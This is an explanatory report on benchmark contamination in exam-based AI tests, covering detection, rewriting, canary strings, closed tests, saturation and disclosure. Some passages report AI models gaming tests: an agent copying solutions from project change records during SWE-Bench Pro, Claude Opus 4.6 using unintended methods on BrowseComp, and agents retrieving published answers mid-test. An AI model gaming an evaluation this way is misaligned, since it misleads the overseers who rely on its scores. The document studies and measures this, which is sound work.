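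Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) followed C-Eval's example in *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding*. Their benchmark, TMLU, has 2,981 questions in 37 subjects, from Taiwanese school, university entrance, professional and driving exams. Most of the questions in an earlier benchmark, TMMLU-plus, were on one website, yamol.tw, and the team found text from that site in mC4, a widely used training collection. They wanted TMLU to avoid this weakness.

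The TMLU paper tests whether the file format reduced models' exposure to the questions by running Min-K% on a sample from both TMLU and TMMLU-plus. TMLU's text was less predictable for all six models, which is consistent with less exposure. But the two benchmarks cover different subjects, and TMMLU-plus includes some questions in Simplified Chinese, so its text may be more predictable for other reasons.

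TMLU's worked explanations suggest that its questions also circulate as plain text. TMLU includes explanations for 185 practice questions, five per subject, and 49 of these explanations came from question-and-answer sites and forums, which presumably showed the questions too. The practice questions are separate from the test questions but come from the same exams, so many test questions are probably on such sites as well.

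Taking exam questions from PDFs offers even less protection against contamination now that developers extract text from PDFs on a large scale. The file format also did little to protect C-Eval, since a web search found almost half of its public validation questions. An obscure source probably protects a question better than an unusual format, because fewer pupils have had a reason to copy the question.

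### Papers that pupils sat after the model's release

The surest way to rule out exposure to an exam paper is to test models released before anyone outside the exam board had seen it. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, using South Korea's university entrance exam of November 13, 2025. The exam's writers and reviewers spend about 40 days in isolation beforehand, without electronic devices. The board published the maths paper at 14:10 that day, and within two hours the team had transcribed all 46 questions and begun testing. All 24 models came out before the exam.

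Given the questions as text and the instructions in Korean, GPT-5 Codex answered all 46 correctly, although the text version left out the diagrams for eight of them. Grok 4 got 45 right, GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20B got 44 each, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42, and Llama 4 Maverick got 10. Pyeon and colleagues describe their scores as weighted by each question's points, but the published figures match the unweighted percentage of correct answers. For example, Grok 4's 97.8% is 45 out of 46.

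A similar test on China's Gaokao shows that testers who work quickly may not have the exact exam papers. The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), gave eight models the June 2026 papers. Two experienced teachers marked the essays and worked solutions independently and blind. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first in the physics track with 708 out of 750. The testers didn't have the complete Guangdong geography paper, so they used the one from Shandong province. They pieced together the questions from several versions circulating online, which may differ from the real papers.

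Answers start circulating soon after the questions do. The newspaper used the web versions of the models, which can often search for information. Anyone repeating such a test has to make sure that search is turned off, because otherwise a model could look up answers it hasn't memorised.

High scores on new papers are good evidence that a model can solve this kind of question without having seen the paper, but they don't show how much its scores on older papers are inflated by exposure to them.

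### Comparing new papers with old ones

*mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compares models' results on the 2025 JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, with their results on the exams from 2019 to 2024. GPT-5 did 5.3% worse on the 2025 exam, OpenAI's o3 4.7% worse and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3% worse. Open models did 0.2% to 1.9% better.

The new set has only 190 questions. If a model gets about 80% of them right, the margin of error is nearly six points either way, so each of these drops could be due to chance. A few unusually hard questions could explain why the three leading models all dropped, since they answered the same questions. GPT-5 may also have already seen the 2025 paper, because pupils sat it on May 18, the answers came out on June 2, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August.

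A checker needs about 1,570 old questions and as many new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop in a model that scores around 90%. The Korean maths exam has 46 questions a year, so it would take 34 years to produce enough new ones. Combining subjects or countries gives a larger sample sooner, but makes the old and new questions harder to match.

Exams also change from year to year. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 980 questions from recent mock exams for financial analysts, partly because older questions are more likely to have been in training data. The share of first-level questions that required a calculation fell from 42% in an earlier study's mock exams to 22% in the newer ones, mainly because the syllabus had changed. A model that is weak at arithmetic might score higher on the newer questions, which would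 hide any inflation of its score on the older ones.

GPT-4o scored 66.7% on the written questions at the third level, compared with 46.2% in an earlier study. Patel and colleagues suggest that the newer mock exams and a newer version of the model both contributed to the higher score.

Models may have seen even recent questions. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the best score at the first level, 97.6%, but those questions came from a 2024 practice pack, and Google released the model in November 2025.

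### New papers can contain old problems

A new exam can contain problems that are already online. In February 2025, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web for problems like those in that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found several close matches. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Someone had already asked on Quora, a question-and-answer site, for which bases *b* the number *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7.

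Testing models within hours of an exam rules out training on copies of that exam, but not on older problems that resemble the new ones. Pyeon and colleagues therefore go too far when they say it ensures that no model could have trained on similar problems. People who write problems about the same topics will sometimes have the same idea, so the competition's problems can resemble older ones even if its writers copied nothing. A close variant in the training data counts as exposure whoever wrote it.

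Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *C2LEVA*, warn that many builders of regularly updated tests overlook the difference between new and unseen text. For their own test, they collect recent web text, run Min-K% on it with Llama 3 8B, and discard any text that the score suggests the model has seen. This can remove recycled material, but it also removes text that is merely predictable, and it can miss text that only other models have seen. An exam of 30 or 50 questions is short enough for a person to search for each question and read the closest matches.

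### Rewriting questions: MMLU-CF

Rewriting existing questions takes less work than writing new ones and can produce a much larger test. To build *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites. After removing faulty questions and duplicates, they had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of the rest from 0 to 9 and selected mostly questions around level 6. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude rate the quality of the selected questions and kept those with an average above 4 out of 5.

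They changed the remaining questions in three ways:

1. They reworded the question.
2. They shuffled the options, but kept "None of the above" or "All of the above" in last place.
3. In about half of the questions without such a last option, they replaced a randomly chosen option with "None of the other choices".

The team published 10,000 of the resulting questions and kept another 10,000 closed. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the closed questions, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. The scores at each stage of the rewriting show that much of this 14.6-point difference has causes other than inflation of the MMLU score.

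| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| New questions, before rewriting | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Reworded | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| With "None of the other choices" added | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

More than half of GPT-4o's drop, 8.2 points, appeared before any rewriting. The team deliberately chose harder questions, whereas nearly a third of MMLU's were below level 4. Inflated MMLU scores may explain some of the 8.2 points, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the difference in difficulty.

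Adding "None of the other choices" lowered the score by another 4.5 points. When this phrase replaces the correct option, the model can no longer recognise the right answer and must reject the other three, which is harder whether or not it has seen the question. The other two models lost 4.6 and 4.7 points at this step. Such similar losses in models of very different ability suggest that the questions simply became harder.

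Together, rewording and shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score on the new questions by 1.9 points. GPT-4o may have remembered the original wording of these questions, which also came from public websites, but the drop is not evidence that it remembered MMLU. In the paper's appendix, the team made a better comparison by applying the same three rules to MMLU itself. GPT-4o's score fell further on MMLU than on the new questions, which the team takes as a sign that MMLU had leaked. That inference is reasonable, though rewording may also have damaged the two sets of questions to different degrees.

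The "CF" in the name stands for "contamination-free", which is too strong, because a model may still have memorized the content of a correct answer from the original website. Using models to select the questions may also have helped those models. If GPT-4o gives a question a low rating because the model's answer differs from the key, the test loses a question that GPT-4o would have got wrong.

### New passages and new options

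Replacing the passage in a reading test can remove more memorized material than rewording a question. A test writer could replace the Penny Black story with one about a daughter who signals that she has arrived safely by letting her mother's phone ring once and hanging up, so that neither pays for a call. The second question would become why the mother didn't pick up. The correct answer would still be that she already knew the message, and the tempting wrong answer would be that she couldn't afford the call. Remembering Alice, the envelope or Sir Rowland Hill would not help a model answer the question.

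Someone has to check that each answer is still correct. In the new story, nobody invents a stamp, so the fourth and fifth questions would have to be removed.

*CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of replacement for five language tasks, such as recognising the emotion in a tweet. Its program finds the people, places and organisations in a text, looks up recent news about them, and has a language model write a new text with the same correct label. A second step checks the facts and the label, and sends faulty texts back for rewriting.

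Commercial models scored 5.42% lower on the updated texts, and open models scored 3.62% lower. For the two tasks with the largest drops, Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the original texts, or that the new content may have made emotions and opinions harder to judge. Wrong labels could also contribute. Five researchers checked samples of the new texts and rated between 94% and 97% as accurate. If the remaining labels are wrong, even a perfect model would lose three to six points, about as much as the models lost. The original labels contain errors too, so only the difference between the two error rates would affect the comparison.

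New wrong options need similar care. A model can eliminate options that are too weak, while an option too close to the right answer may also be correct. Changing the number of options also changes scores for reasons unrelated to memory. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions and guesses the rest. It scores 85% on average with four options and 82% with ten, the number used in MMLU-Pro.

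### Closed questions and delayed keys

Keeping a test closed prevents new copies from spreading, as long as its operators are careful. MMLU-CF also compares models' scores on its public and closed halves to detect leaks. Before the public half was released, 96% of the differences between models' scores on the two halves were below one point. For a model that scores around 70%, chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than 1.3 points, so a model that later scores two points higher on the public half has probably learned from it. But this check misses exposure to the original web pages, which would raise scores on both halves.

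Outsiders can't check the answer key of a closed test. Researchers found many of MMLU's errors only because the questions and answers were public. Outsiders also have to rely on the test's owner to run their models or trust the published scores.

Questions can also leak during testing. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the test's owner has to send the company every question. If the company stores the questions and later trains on them, the next model will have seen the questions but not the answers, which a strong model could supply. The owner can ask the company to agree not to keep the questions, but usually can't check whether it complies.

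An easier option is to publish the questions and withhold the answer key, for a time or permanently, as C-Eval does for its test questions. Anyone can then run the test and submit answers for marking. This worked better when models were weak, but frontier models now do so well on C-Eval that anyone can use one to produce a nearly complete key in an afternoon. Teachers will also post their own solutions to a school exam, however long the exam board waits to release the key.

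### Encrypted files, canary strings and watermarks

Builders who share a test can still make accidental exposure less likely by encrypting it. Li, Wong and colleagues release C2LEVA, a test with 22 tasks in English and Chinese, as an encrypted archive under a licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. A crawler that collects the archive can't read the questions unless a user posts the unpacked files. Encryption doesn't prevent deliberate cheating, because anyone with the password can open the archive.

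A canary string is a long random code that builders put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the code, because a model that does so must have seen it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks published in 2022, popularized the idea. The string protects a test only if developers filter for it. OpenAI discovered that it had mistakenly mixed parts of BIG-bench into GPT-4's training data, and left the test out of its results.

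Canary strings offer little protection against other copies of an exam, such as the teacher's original paper or pupils' flashcards, because those copies don't contain the string. Paraphrasing also removes it. GPQA's files contain a canary string, but a program that rewrites only the question, as in Soofi S's QA-base, produces text without it.

Watermarks are meant to catch developers who deliberately train on a test. Li, Wong and colleagues added random sequences of characters to some of their questions. If a model later assigns these sequences a higher probability than other random sequences of the same kind, it was probably trained on the marked files. This check has a fair control, unlike a comparison between old and new exams, because the builder could equally well have chosen any of the other sequences.

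But the extra characters can confuse the models. Watermarking a test of factual knowledge lowered the score in 23 of 30 cases (15 models in two languages). The average loss was about 12% of the original score, and Claude 3.5's accuracy in Chinese dropped from 43.8% to 27.0%. The team therefore marks only a small part of the test and aims to keep the loss below 5%. The builder of an exam-based test could put the mark on a separate line of the file and remove that line before testing a model, but a cheating developer could remove it just as easily.

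### Private tests also become saturated

A secret test can stop being useful even if nobody leaks it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML 2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues compared 56 public benchmarks with four private ones and found no meaningful difference in saturation. They conclude that builders should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

The study measures saturation by comparing the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty of that gap:

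*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation = exp(−*R*²).

A value near 1 means the top five models are too close to separate, and the researchers call anything from 0.7 upwards high. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its number of questions. A test with 10,000 questions counts as having 100. If its top five models score around 90% and span two points, its saturation is 0.80, which is high. With the actual number of questions, the same gap would be nearly five standard errors, and saturation would be close to 0. A builder who wants to know whether a test still separates two models should calculate the standard error from the actual number of questions.

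Four private tests are also too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate among private tests could be anywhere between 7% and 93%. The study measured saturation at one point in time, so it can't directly show how fast each test became saturated.

Even a precise result would be weak evidence about contamination, because a private test becomes saturated when models learn the subject, and a public one when they learn the subject, the questions or both. Keeping the questions secret can prevent inflated scores, but the questions still become too easy as models improve, so a closed exam test needs new, harder questions from time to time, just as a public one does.

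Benchmark age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Saturation affected 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller standard error. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that builders make tests larger, update them regularly, publish margins of error, and set retirement rules when they design a test.

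### What examination boards do

Examination boards have long had to deal with candidates who know the questions in advance. Many boards, including South Korea's, write a new paper for every sitting and publish it afterwards. Boards that test people throughout the year can't do this, so they draw on a large bank of questions and limit how often each one appears.

*Controlling Item-Exposure Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Sympson and Hetter, 1985) describes a standard way to limit how many candidates see each question in an adaptive test, where a computer chooses questions to suit the candidate. When the computer selects a question, it shows that question only with a certain probability and otherwise moves on to another. If the computer would select a question for 50% of candidates and the board wants no more than 20% to see it, that probability is 0.4.

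The owner of a closed AI test could also use only part of its question bank each time. If each run uses a random 500 of 10,000 questions, a company sees 5% of the bank in one run but about 64% after 20 runs, so the owner has to keep adding questions. The smaller sample also makes scores less precise, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points for a model that scores 90%.

Boards adjust for papers of different difficulty by equating them, which means converting marks on one paper to the scale of another. Kolen and Brennan describe the main methods in their textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* (2014). If similar groups of candidates sit both papers, the simplest useful conversion is

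equated score = *m*(old) + [*s*(old) / *s*(new)] × [score − *m*(new)],

where *m* is the average mark on a paper and *s* its standard deviation. Suppose the old paper has an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new one an average of 64 and a standard deviation of 12. A mark of 76 on the new paper is then worth 80 on the old one. When the groups differ in ability, boards include some of the same questions in both papers and use them to estimate the difference.

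Evaluators can test the same language models on both papers. But if all the models had been exposed to the old paper, the new one would seem harder by comparison, and equating would add the inflation back to the new scores. ConStat has the same problem with shared exposure. Having pupils sit both papers under exam conditions would give a better conversion, but it would cost much more.

Boards also screen results for signs that candidates knew questions beforehand. Cizek and Wollack's *Handbook of Quantitative Methods for Detecting Cheating on Tests* (2017) collects many of the methods. Boards can compare a candidate's results on questions that may have leaked with their results on secure ones, allowing for difficulty. They can also look for hard questions that a candidate answered correctly in very little time. *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive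 Testing* (van der Linden and Guo, 2008) presents a statistical model for such response times.

These methods work because most candidates have not seen the questions, so their results show how hard each question is and how long it normally takes. Language models may have seen the questions in a popular exam, so anyone using these methods to check models needs secure questions whose difficulty is known from pupils' results.

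### A schedule for release, monitoring and retirement

This schedule is for an exam-based test with a public part and a closed part. The intervals are a starting point, and a test that many developers use will need shorter ones.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Search for close matches to every question and have people check the key. Split the questions at random into a public set, a closed set and a sealed reserve, keeping all the questions on one passage together. Run the same models on all three sets to check that they are equally hard. |
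| At release | Publish the public set in an encrypted archive with a canary string. Publish the scoring procedure, the margins of error and the rules for retirement. |
| For each major new model | Compare its scores on the public and closed sets. If the public score is higher by more than the margin of error, report only the closed score. |
| Every six months | Search for distinctive phrases from the closed set. Use a downloaded index where possible, because a search engine may store the queries. |
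| Every year | Replace some of the closed questions with questions from the reserve. Run the same models on the old and new versions and equate the scores. |
| Retirement | Stop using the test to rank models when the leading ones have been too close to separate for two updates in a row. Withdraw the closed set sooner if copies of it appear online. Then publish all the questions and answers so that others can check the old results. |

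## What contamination means for capability and safety claims

Most people who rely on an exam-based score can't build a new test, so they have to decide whether an old, partly exposed one still supports the claim they care about. Two points of inflation hardly matter to the claim that a model can pass a medical exam, but they could reverse the order of two models on a leaderboard.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

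Suppose a model scores 85% on an exam with a pass mark of 60%, and a search suggests that 28% of the questions were exposed. Assume the exposed questions are as hard for the model as the rest. Even if it answered from memory every exposed question it would otherwise have missed, its unaided score would be about 79%, so it would still pass. But the evidence doesn't show that the model can answer 85% of such questions, because the true figure could be anywhere from 79% to 85%. Without an estimate of exposure, the score wouldn't safely support even the claim that the model can pass.

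Contamination can also exaggerate progress over time, because newer models usually learn from newer text, which contains more exam questions. Li and colleagues found that, for exam-based tests, the share of questions available online rose by up to 21 percentage points between 2017–2020 and 2020–2023. Suppose the share of test questions that models have seen grows from 8% to 29%, and models remember the answers to 30% of the seen questions they would otherwise get wrong. If older and newer models would both score 70% without remembered answers, their measured scores would still rise from 70.7% to 72.6%.

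A rise of two points over several years may therefore be due to exposure alone. The rise on MMLU from 48.9% in 2020 to a median of 92.5% in October 2026 is far too large for that. A model with the ability of the best one in 2020 would still score below 64% if 29% of the questions were exposed and it remembered all their answers.

When models are compared with people, the human score is often less reliable than the model score. The median MMLU score for frontier models is 2.7 points above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. Contamination probably inflates the model score by less than one point, but the expert estimate is partly guesswork, so the lead was never good evidence that models know more than experts. A fairer comparison uses a new exam paper that neither the candidates nor the models have seen.

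Reddy M and Karmakar argue that contamination explains much of the models' apparent advantage over experts. They estimate that removing exposed questions would lower accuracy in science, technology and maths by 5.4 points. They did not measure this drop, but calculated it as

estimated gain = accuracy × exposed share × 0.4,

with an accuracy of 74% and an exposed share of 18.1%. In this formula, the gain grows with the model's accuracy, although a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers left to correct. To gain 5.4 points and end up at 74%, a model would have to remember about 95% of the exposed answers it would otherwise have missed.

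### Two three-point leads

When two models were trained on the same questions and memorized them equally well, the exposure slightly narrows the gap between their scores but doesn't change their order. A lead is more doubtful if only the leading model was trained on the questions.

Suppose Model A leads Model B by three points on MMLU, which has about 14,000 test questions. Suppose also that Model A's training data included 28% of those questions and Model B's included none, and that memorization lets Model A correctly answer 30% of the exposed questions it would otherwise miss, a rate near the top of the range in fine-tuning experiments.

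| | Strong models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 93% | 73% |
| Model B's score | 90% | 70% |
| Inflation of Model A's score | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Lead without inflation | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Margin of error for the lead | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

The strong model still leads, but the weaker model's lead shrinks to half a point, which could be chance. If the strong model had memorized every exposed answer, its score would be inflated by 2.7 points and its lead would disappear. Memorization that complete is unlikely unless the questions were repeated often or late in training.

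On a smaller test, the margin of error can matter more than contamination. With 500 questions, the margin of error on the strong models' lead is about 3.5 points, so a three-point lead is inconclusive even if neither model had seen any of the questions before. Researchers often skip this check. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

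### Why saturation can matter more than inflation

On an easy school exam, exposure can't raise a good model's score much. The median score for frontier models on ARC's Challenge Set is 95.5%. If 34% of the questions were exposed, as in DCLM-baseline, and models remembered the answers to 30% of the exposed questions they would otherwise miss, exposure would inflate the score by about half a percentage point. Correcting for this would not change the conclusion that these models can answer nearly all the questions.

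The score can't measure how much the models know beyond what the exam covers. A model that has just mastered school science and one that can do physics research might both score around 95%, and a new exam of the same difficulty would not separate them either.

Errors in the answer key also matter more when scores are near the maximum. An estimated 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, about the same as the 7% that the strong Model A gets wrong. Its three-point lead remains after allowing for plausible inflation, but may partly reflect how often each model's answers match a faulty key. Scoring both models on corrected questions would help show which one answers more of them correctly.

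### Tests of dangerous knowledge

Some safety tests, such as the multiple-choice Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), measure whether a model knows things that could help someone cause harm. WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026).

A model that remembers WMDP's answers seems to have more dangerous knowledge than it does. This error usually leads to caution, because a developer may add safeguards that the model doesn't need, but those safeguards can block legitimate work in biology or security. Inflated scores can also push the test towards saturation, so that developers can no longer use it to detect when a later model really knows more.

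Memorized answers are a bigger problem in studies of unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that researchers interpret lower accuracy on WMDP as a sign that the model has forgotten the knowledge, and higher accuracy as a sign that the removal failed. Either interpretation can be wrong if the model has memorized the questions.

Suppose unlearning removes all of the dangerous knowledge, but the model still remembers the correct answer letters for 20% of the questions. It guesses the rest and scores 40% instead of the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers would conclude that much of the knowledge remained.

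A test can also understate what a model knows if researchers used the test questions to train the model to forget. *EvoMU* (2026) trained models to forget WMDP's biology questions, then measured forgetting by the drop in accuracy on WMDP's biology test. If the same questions are used for both training and testing, a model can learn to avoid the correct options without losing the knowledge behind them. New questions about the same facts, preferably without answer options, would be a better check.

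The source of the knowledge is also uncertain. WMDP comes with a set of texts called the forget corpus, from which models are supposed to have learned the tested knowledge. *SHRED* (2026) searched this corpus for words of at least seven characters from the correct answers. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, but many of the matches were coincidences. A model could therefore forget the whole corpus and still answer many questions from what it learned elsewhere. The search looked for words from the answers rather than for the questions, so these percentages are not exposure rates.

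### Tests of good conduct

Other safety tests measure how a model behaves. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a misconception. BBQ tests for social stereotypes. A question might mention an older man and a younger man and ask which of them can't use a computer. If the text doesn't say, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information.

On these tests, remembered answers make a model look safer than it is. A model may choose the right option on BBQ because it has seen the question, yet rely on the same stereotype when it summarises a job application. The effect can look small in percentage points and still be large as a share of the model's failures. If the model fails equally often on exposed and clean questions when it has no memory of them, then

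observed failure rate = actual failure rate × (1 − *f* · *r*),

where *f* is the exposed share of the test and *r* the share of failures on exposed questions that memory prevents, as in the formula for inflation. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to 4% of new questions. If half the test was exposed and *r* is 0.8, its failure rate on the test is only 2.4%. Users would then see two thirds more bad answers than the test suggests.

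Training on such questions can also produce real improvement. Developers train models to be truthful and to avoid stereotypes, and training on TruthfulQA might make a model more truthful in general. If so, the model should also do better on new questions about other misconceptions.

Some evidence suggests that models were exposed to TruthfulQA during training. The audit of Soofi S found paraphrased TruthfulQA questions in QA-base, which Droste and colleagues list as repeated ten times in the annealing data. The effect on the model's truthfulness score is unknown. Weaker evidence comes from *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, where the hidden-option check flagged the small model gemma-7b as contaminated on TruthfulQA.

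Measurements of exposure for BBQ and WMDP are much harder to find. The Bing search by Li and colleagues covered neither benchmark. Both benchmarks' questions are public, so developers can search their own training data for them. Until developers publish the results, a good BBQ score supports only a limited claim about a model's behaviour on BBQ's questions.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

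On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. In each of the 500 tasks, a model has to fix a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and automated tests that the model can't see then check the fix. OpenAI had helped create the test in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and remove the faulty ones.

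OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision. The first is that many of the benchmark's tasks were still faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In most of these, the automated tests required something that the task description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model working only from the descriptions could hardly score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

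The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced exact details of some tasks or their published fixes. For one task, Gemini did this when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes during the questioning and could have given hints, though another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

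This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how much that inflated its score. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks from memory, those tasks alone added about six points to its score.

The case is only a partial parallel for school exams. Reproducing several lines of code is much better evidence of memorization than choosing the correct letter on a multiple-choice question. A model can work out the answer to a sound exam question, but memorization may be almost the only way to pass a hidden test that requires an unstated function name. The closest exam equivalent of such a test is a question with a wrong answer in the key. Coding models also need to learn from popular projects such as Django, so developers can't leave those projects out of the training data. OpenAI gave two reasons for retiring the benchmark, so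 its decision doesn't show that contamination alone would have been enough.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes during the test.

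### Answers found during the test

A model that can look things up may find the answers even if its developer kept every test question out of the training data. A training cutoff doesn't help either, because someone can post the answers after the model's release.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of contamination on six medical tests, including several made from exams. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an AI agent that runs many searches before it answers. They recorded whether the agent found a page related to the benchmark, one with the question, or one with both the question and its answer.

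On MedMCQA, which is built from Indian entrance exams, the agent found both the question and its published answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the published answers raised the score by about 2.5 points. Allowing web search raised the score by 14.9 points, from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of the improvement probably came from ordinary medical information.

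The main reported figure is score inflation of up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those where its searches returned no benchmark-related address (20.8%). But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can have raised its score by at most about two points.

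Commercial agents find published answers too. On 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US licensing exams, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so there was almost no room for search to raise the score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had used unintended methods to solve some problems in BrowseComp, a test of web research. The company lowered the model's scores by a fraction of a point.

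For an exam that is meant to test knowledge, the simplest solution is to turn off web access. If searching is part of the task, the evaluator can restrict the model to a fixed collection of documents and record every query and page. The collection must not include the test's own sources. Valyu, an agent that appears to use selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, opened no answer pages for the MedQA questions, but Wang and colleagues found a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, a test made from PubMed articles.

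### How much a contaminated score can still tell us

Some critics think contamination has made benchmark scores nearly useless as evidence of ability. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, write that contamination "can rarely be ruled out", which makes a score weaker evidence of a capability. They cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, kinds of model access and stages of training. They also argue that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible, but their point about scores doesn't depend on that.

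*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* found that, for 8 of 13 tests, more than half of the items on average were flagged as appearing in Llama 1's training text, though some of those matches may be common phrases. Outsiders often cannot check for such overlap. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found that only nine developers had published enough information by September 2024. Four had released their training data, and five had published their methods and results.

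Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison in which GPT-4 solved all ten competitive programming problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. The sample is small, but the difference is hard to dismiss. OpenAI had initially reported no contamination for these problems.

Other evidence suggests that scores remain informative. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched several collections of training text and did not find 67 of 82 test sets. The collections are now old, and the search counted an item only if one document contained all its input text, so it would have missed many altered copies. New exams provide better evidence. Models showed no significant drop on Vietnam's 2026 papers, and GPT-5 Codex scored perfectly on a new Korean maths exam. In LeakScale, models remembered at most 14% of the planted answers they would otherwise have missed.

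The sceptics go too far when they conclude that a score means little if exposure is unknown. Landgrebe and Smith point out that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at its release, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, though they acknowledge that the new tasks were harder. Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks reached 80.3%. Broken tasks and copied solutions make that figure unreliable, but the early scores clearly didn't mark a lasting limit.

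The reassuring results show a small effect in most models, but they don't rule out a large one in a particular model. Soofi S gained 11 points on GPQA-Diamond with no sign in its training curve that test questions were in the data. A score can support a broad claim, such as that a model has mastered most school science, without showing whether the model is two points better than a competitor.

### What a report should disclose

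Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish either their training data or figures on its overlap with every public test they report. They compare this to statisticians publishing confidence intervals with their results, and would let each developer choose how to measure overlap. Because different methods can give very different figures for the same test, the figures are useful only with a full description of the method.

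A general warning about contamination is not enough. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 mentions evidence of memorisation beside its SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic's announcement for Claude Opus 4.7 has a footnote saying that its checks flagged some of the problems. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard score should come with an audit trail, including the results of manual reviews, any hidden requirements, the steps taken against leaks, and a second score on a cleaner part of the test.

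For an exam-based test, a useful report would disclose the following:

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The test's version, number of questions, scoring procedure and margins of error | A small lead may be due to chance or a different procedure |
| The training text searched, including post-training data, and the matching rule | A narrow search can miss most exposed questions |
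| The share of questions found with and without their correct answers, and how many matches people checked | A copied passage helps less than a copied answer |
| Scores on the full test and the clean subset, with the number of questions in each | A clean score based on a few dozen questions is unreliable |
| The date of the newest text used at any stage of training, and the date the exam became public | A stated knowledge cutoff may leave out post-training |
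| Whether the model had web access, and how often it opened a page with the answer | Clean training data doesn't prevent exposure during the test |
| Known errors in the answer key, and the score with a corrected key | Near the maximum, these errors can decide the ranking |
| For a safety test, whether training included its questions or close variants | The model may look safer, or its knowledge may seem to be gone |

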